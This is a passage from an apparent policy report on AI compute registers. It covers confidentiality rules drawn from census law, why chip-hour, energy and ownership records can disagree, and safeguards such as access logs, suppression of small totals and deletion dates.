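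A compute register that published the home addresses or birth dates of customers' owners would be open to the same challenge. It would be safer to publish the names of companies and their models and let only authorised officials see details of the owners. If those details were kept in a separate system, a court could close the public part without ending investigators' access to them.

### What statistical laws would imply

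Some governments promise never to use survey answers against the people and companies that supply them. In the United States, section 9 of the census law allows the Census Bureau to use individual answers only for statistics. The sharing rules in export law don't apply to these answers, so a census official who learned of an illegal chip shipment from a company's survey form couldn't pass the form to BIS.

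The promise of census confidentiality did not at first cover companies' own copies of their forms. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could demand a paper company's file copies, and Congress protected such copies the following year. A compute survey would need the same protection, because otherwise another agency could get the data by demanding the developer's copy.

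If a compute register worked this way, developers would have less reason to understate their figures, but officials couldn't use the register to punish a developer that did. The regulator might therefore want two separate collections, an anonymous survey for statistics and a register for enforcement. Suppose the survey showed that large training runs had used 500 million chip-hours in a year, while the developers in the register accounted for only 300 million. The regulator would know that the register was probably incomplete, but it would need other evidence to find out which developer was missing.

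### When the records don't match

Records made for different purposes can disagree even if all of them are true, and an official who combines them may wrongly conclude that one is false.

One cause is that the same word can mean different things. Providers often bill for the chips a customer reserves, whether or not it uses them. If the illustrative developer reserved its 16,000 chips for 90 days and trained for 66, the invoice would show about 35 million chip-hours instead of the 25 million used for training. At 40% utilisation, an official would calculate 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the invoice. The correct figure of 3.6 × 10²⁵ would then appear outside the European Commission's 30% margin of error.

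Reporting periods cause similar errors. Suppose the run started on 1 December in a data centre that opened that day. The site's energy return for the calendar year would cover only the first 31 days, or about 17 of the run's 35 gigawatt-hours. Someone who used that return to check the whole run would conclude that the site had used less than half the electricity the run needed.

Companies are also hard to match across records. An invoice may name a subsidiary, while the US chip rule applies according to where the ultimate parent is located. If the subsidiary changes owner in March and the regulator sorts records by current parent, the new owner will appear responsible for a run the subsidiary finished in February. Resellers can cause double counting. If a provider sells 25 million chip-hours to a reseller, which resells them to a developer, adding up the two companies' sales gives 50 million.

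A regulator can avoid many of these mistakes by storing the original definition, dates and legal entity with every figure. It should also let the company explain a discrepancy before treating it as evidence of a false report. This takes time, so reuse may save less money than it appears to.

### Safeguards on reuse

The office that collected the data can often answer a question without handing over its files. For example, if a developer claims that a site has only 4,000 chips, the AI regulator could ask the energy office whether the site's annual energy consumption is consistent with that number. The energy office would answer only yes or no. Within a compute register, one team could hold customers' identities and another their usage records, with a code linking the two. Investigators would have to give a reason before anyone matched identities to usage.

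These restrictions are hard to enforce without an access log, which records who opened a file, when and why. The Defense Production Act's penalties for leaking information, for instance, are of little use if nobody can tell which officials saw the information. Someone outside the investigating team should review the log, since a team that misuses the data is unlikely to report itself.

Publishing only totals protects companies when enough of them contribute. If a country has two large compute providers, each can subtract its own chip-hours from the national total to find the other's. Statistical offices therefore often withhold a total that has very few contributors or consists mostly of one company's figure. Because a few companies hold so much of the world's AI compute, a regulator might have to withhold many national totals or combine figures from several countries or years.

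Deletion dates limit how long data can be reused for other purposes. Article 78 requires deletion when the data is no longer needed but doesn't set a date, so officials could keep postponing it. A compute law could set a short retention period for sign-in logs and a longer one for chip-hour records, which officials may need to check a run years later. The law could let officials keep records relevant to an open investigation for longer, while still requiring them to delete the rest on schedule.
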